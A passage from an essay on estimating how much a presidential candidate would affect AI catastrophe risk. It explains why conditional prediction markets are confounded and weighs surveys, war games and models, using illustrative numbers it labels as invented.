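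More traders wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that a conditional forecast is not an estimate of cause and effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with seven equally likely futures. Voters must choose between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush and want to avoid a nuclear attack by North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un:

- In four futures, Kim stays in power. Clinton wins two of these and Bush wins two, and there is one attack under each.
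- In three futures, rebels overthrow Kim and there is no attack. Clinton wins one of these and Bush wins two.

The choice of president makes no difference to whether Kim attacks in any of the seven futures, so the chance of an attack is 2 in 7 whoever voters choose. But Clinton wins in three futures and Bush in four, and each group includes one attack. Accurate forecasts would therefore put the chance of an attack at 33% if Clinton wins and 25% if Bush wins. Voters who relied on these forecasts would prefer Bush, even though electing him would not reduce the risk.

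For AI, the mistake could make the safer candidate look more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a serious AI accident may happen before an election. It would help a cautious candidate and also reveal that AI is more dangerous than people thought:

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this happening | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the cautious candidate wins | 80% | 30% |
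| Catastrophe probability if she wins | 25% | 5% |
| Catastrophe probability if her opponent wins | 30% | 10% |

The candidate lowers the risk by 5 points in both the dangerous world and the safer one. But she wins mostly in the dangerous world, so a perfect forecaster would put the risk at 19.5% if she wins and 14.4% if her opponent does. Anyone who treated that difference as her effect would wrongly conclude that she raises the risk by about 5 points.

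Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* warns that conditional markets have the same problems as observational studies unless the people who set them up are careful. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), about the proposal to let prediction markets choose policies, makes the comparison with studies of vitamin D. People with high levels are less likely to die, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so the vitamin itself may do little.

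Forecasters could partly fix this by giving separate answers for a world with an accident and one without. In the example, both pairs of answers would show the true difference of 5 points. But each further event doubles the number of cases, so ten events would require more than a thousand pairs of forecasts, and people would disagree about which events to include. Alternatively, a country could promise to let the market choose its president and cancel all bets on the loser, as the post about Clinton and Bush suggests, but no country is likely to do this.

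Asking shortly before the vote is more practical, because little can still happen that would affect both the result and the risk. Readers of the post also pointed to work by the economist Robin Hanson on markets about close elections. When a result is nearly a tie, luck plays a large part in who wins, so we can infer less about the state of the world from the result.

Forecasts that depend on an unlikely winner need extra caution. If a candidate has a 5% chance of winning, a market conditional on that win will refund traders 95% of the time, so they have little reason to correct a bad price. *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets* advises people never to cite markets with an unlikely condition, which rules out markets on most of the 10 to 20 contenders for 2028. Traders who correctly predict the end of civilisation can't collect their winnings, so questions about laws, inspections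 and delayed releases would work better than questions about catastrophe itself.

### Surveys, war games and models

Researchers can also survey experts. But a single overall estimate, like the 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers, combines all the governments and rivalries the respondents have in mind, so researchers can't use it to work out how much either one matters. It would be more useful to ask each expert for all four numbers in the table of governments and rivalries, assuming that a coin toss decides who governs. Respondents then can't treat the winner as a clue about how dangerous the world is.

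No group of experts knows enough to answer every question. AI researchers are better placed to judge timing and how much risk a safeguard would remove, while former officials and political scientists know more about what presidents do and whether their orders are followed. Many respondents will also favour one party. A survey could reduce this bias by describing a leader's record and advisers without naming the leader, although respondents might guess who it is.

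In a war game, people play governments and companies and respond to each other. This can reveal reactions that a survey would miss, such as a rival treating a pause as a trick. But a single game can't show how much the leader affected the outcome. To estimate that, organisers would have to repeat the same scenario many times and change only the leader's instructions.

Even then the results would be rough. Suppose the two sides reach an agreement in 12 of 20 games with a cautious leader and in 6 of 20 with a reckless one. The difference is 30 percentage points, but with so few games the margin of error is about 29 points either way. The players also know that no one will die or lose an election, and a group of analysts may not act like the people who reach high office. War games are probably better for finding out what could go wrong with a plan than for estimating a president's influence.

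Models let researchers change one factor and hold the rest constant, which avoids the confounding in conditional forecasts. They are most useful for estimating how much risk a policy would remove if it took effect, and much less useful for estimating whether a leader would choose it. Gan, for instance, compares a race with a situation in which every company obeys a rule, which is a larger difference than any election would make.

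A model can also show that some beliefs are inconsistent with each other. In Gan's model, a catastrophe probability below about 12% at full speed is incompatible with the racing speed he assumes, no matter how much arriving early helps a company win the prize. But this doesn't tell us what the real risk is.

### What would change the estimate most

The best evidence about timing would be how much AI research can be automated. If AI systems start completing whole research projects on their own in 2027, more of the decisive choices will probably fall in the current presidential term. If progress stalls for several years, both this term and the next will matter less. A binding treaty could also make the decisive choices come earlier, since later leaders would inherit its limits.

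Voters can judge whether leaders would differ by looking for actions that require a candidate to give something up. Turning down money from AI companies, voting for a rule that donors oppose, or naming advisers who have taken the risks seriously for years means more than a promise to be careful with AI, which almost anyone can make. If both nominees promised to keep the same safety law and had records that made this believable, the chance of a difference between them would fall sharply.

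Follow-through will depend partly on the courts. The lawsuit over the June letter could show how far a president can stretch export law to control AI models. Voluntary audits will provide some evidence once outside auditors start work, especially if they find a problem and the company changes its plans. An order to delay a profitable model by several months would be the most informative event. If the company obeyed and didn't continue the work in secret, the middle value of 50% would look too low.

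The risk removed has the widest range in the table, from 2 to 20 points, so it is where research could teach us the most. Researchers could give some models several extra months of testing and record which dangerous behaviours they find and whether developers can fix them. They would then need to check whether the same fixes work on stronger models, because a delay now is supposed to make later systems safer. If the fixes kept failing and the estimate fell from 10 points to 2, the leader effect in the middle case would drop from 0.75 points to 0.15, even if the president did everything the voter hoped for.
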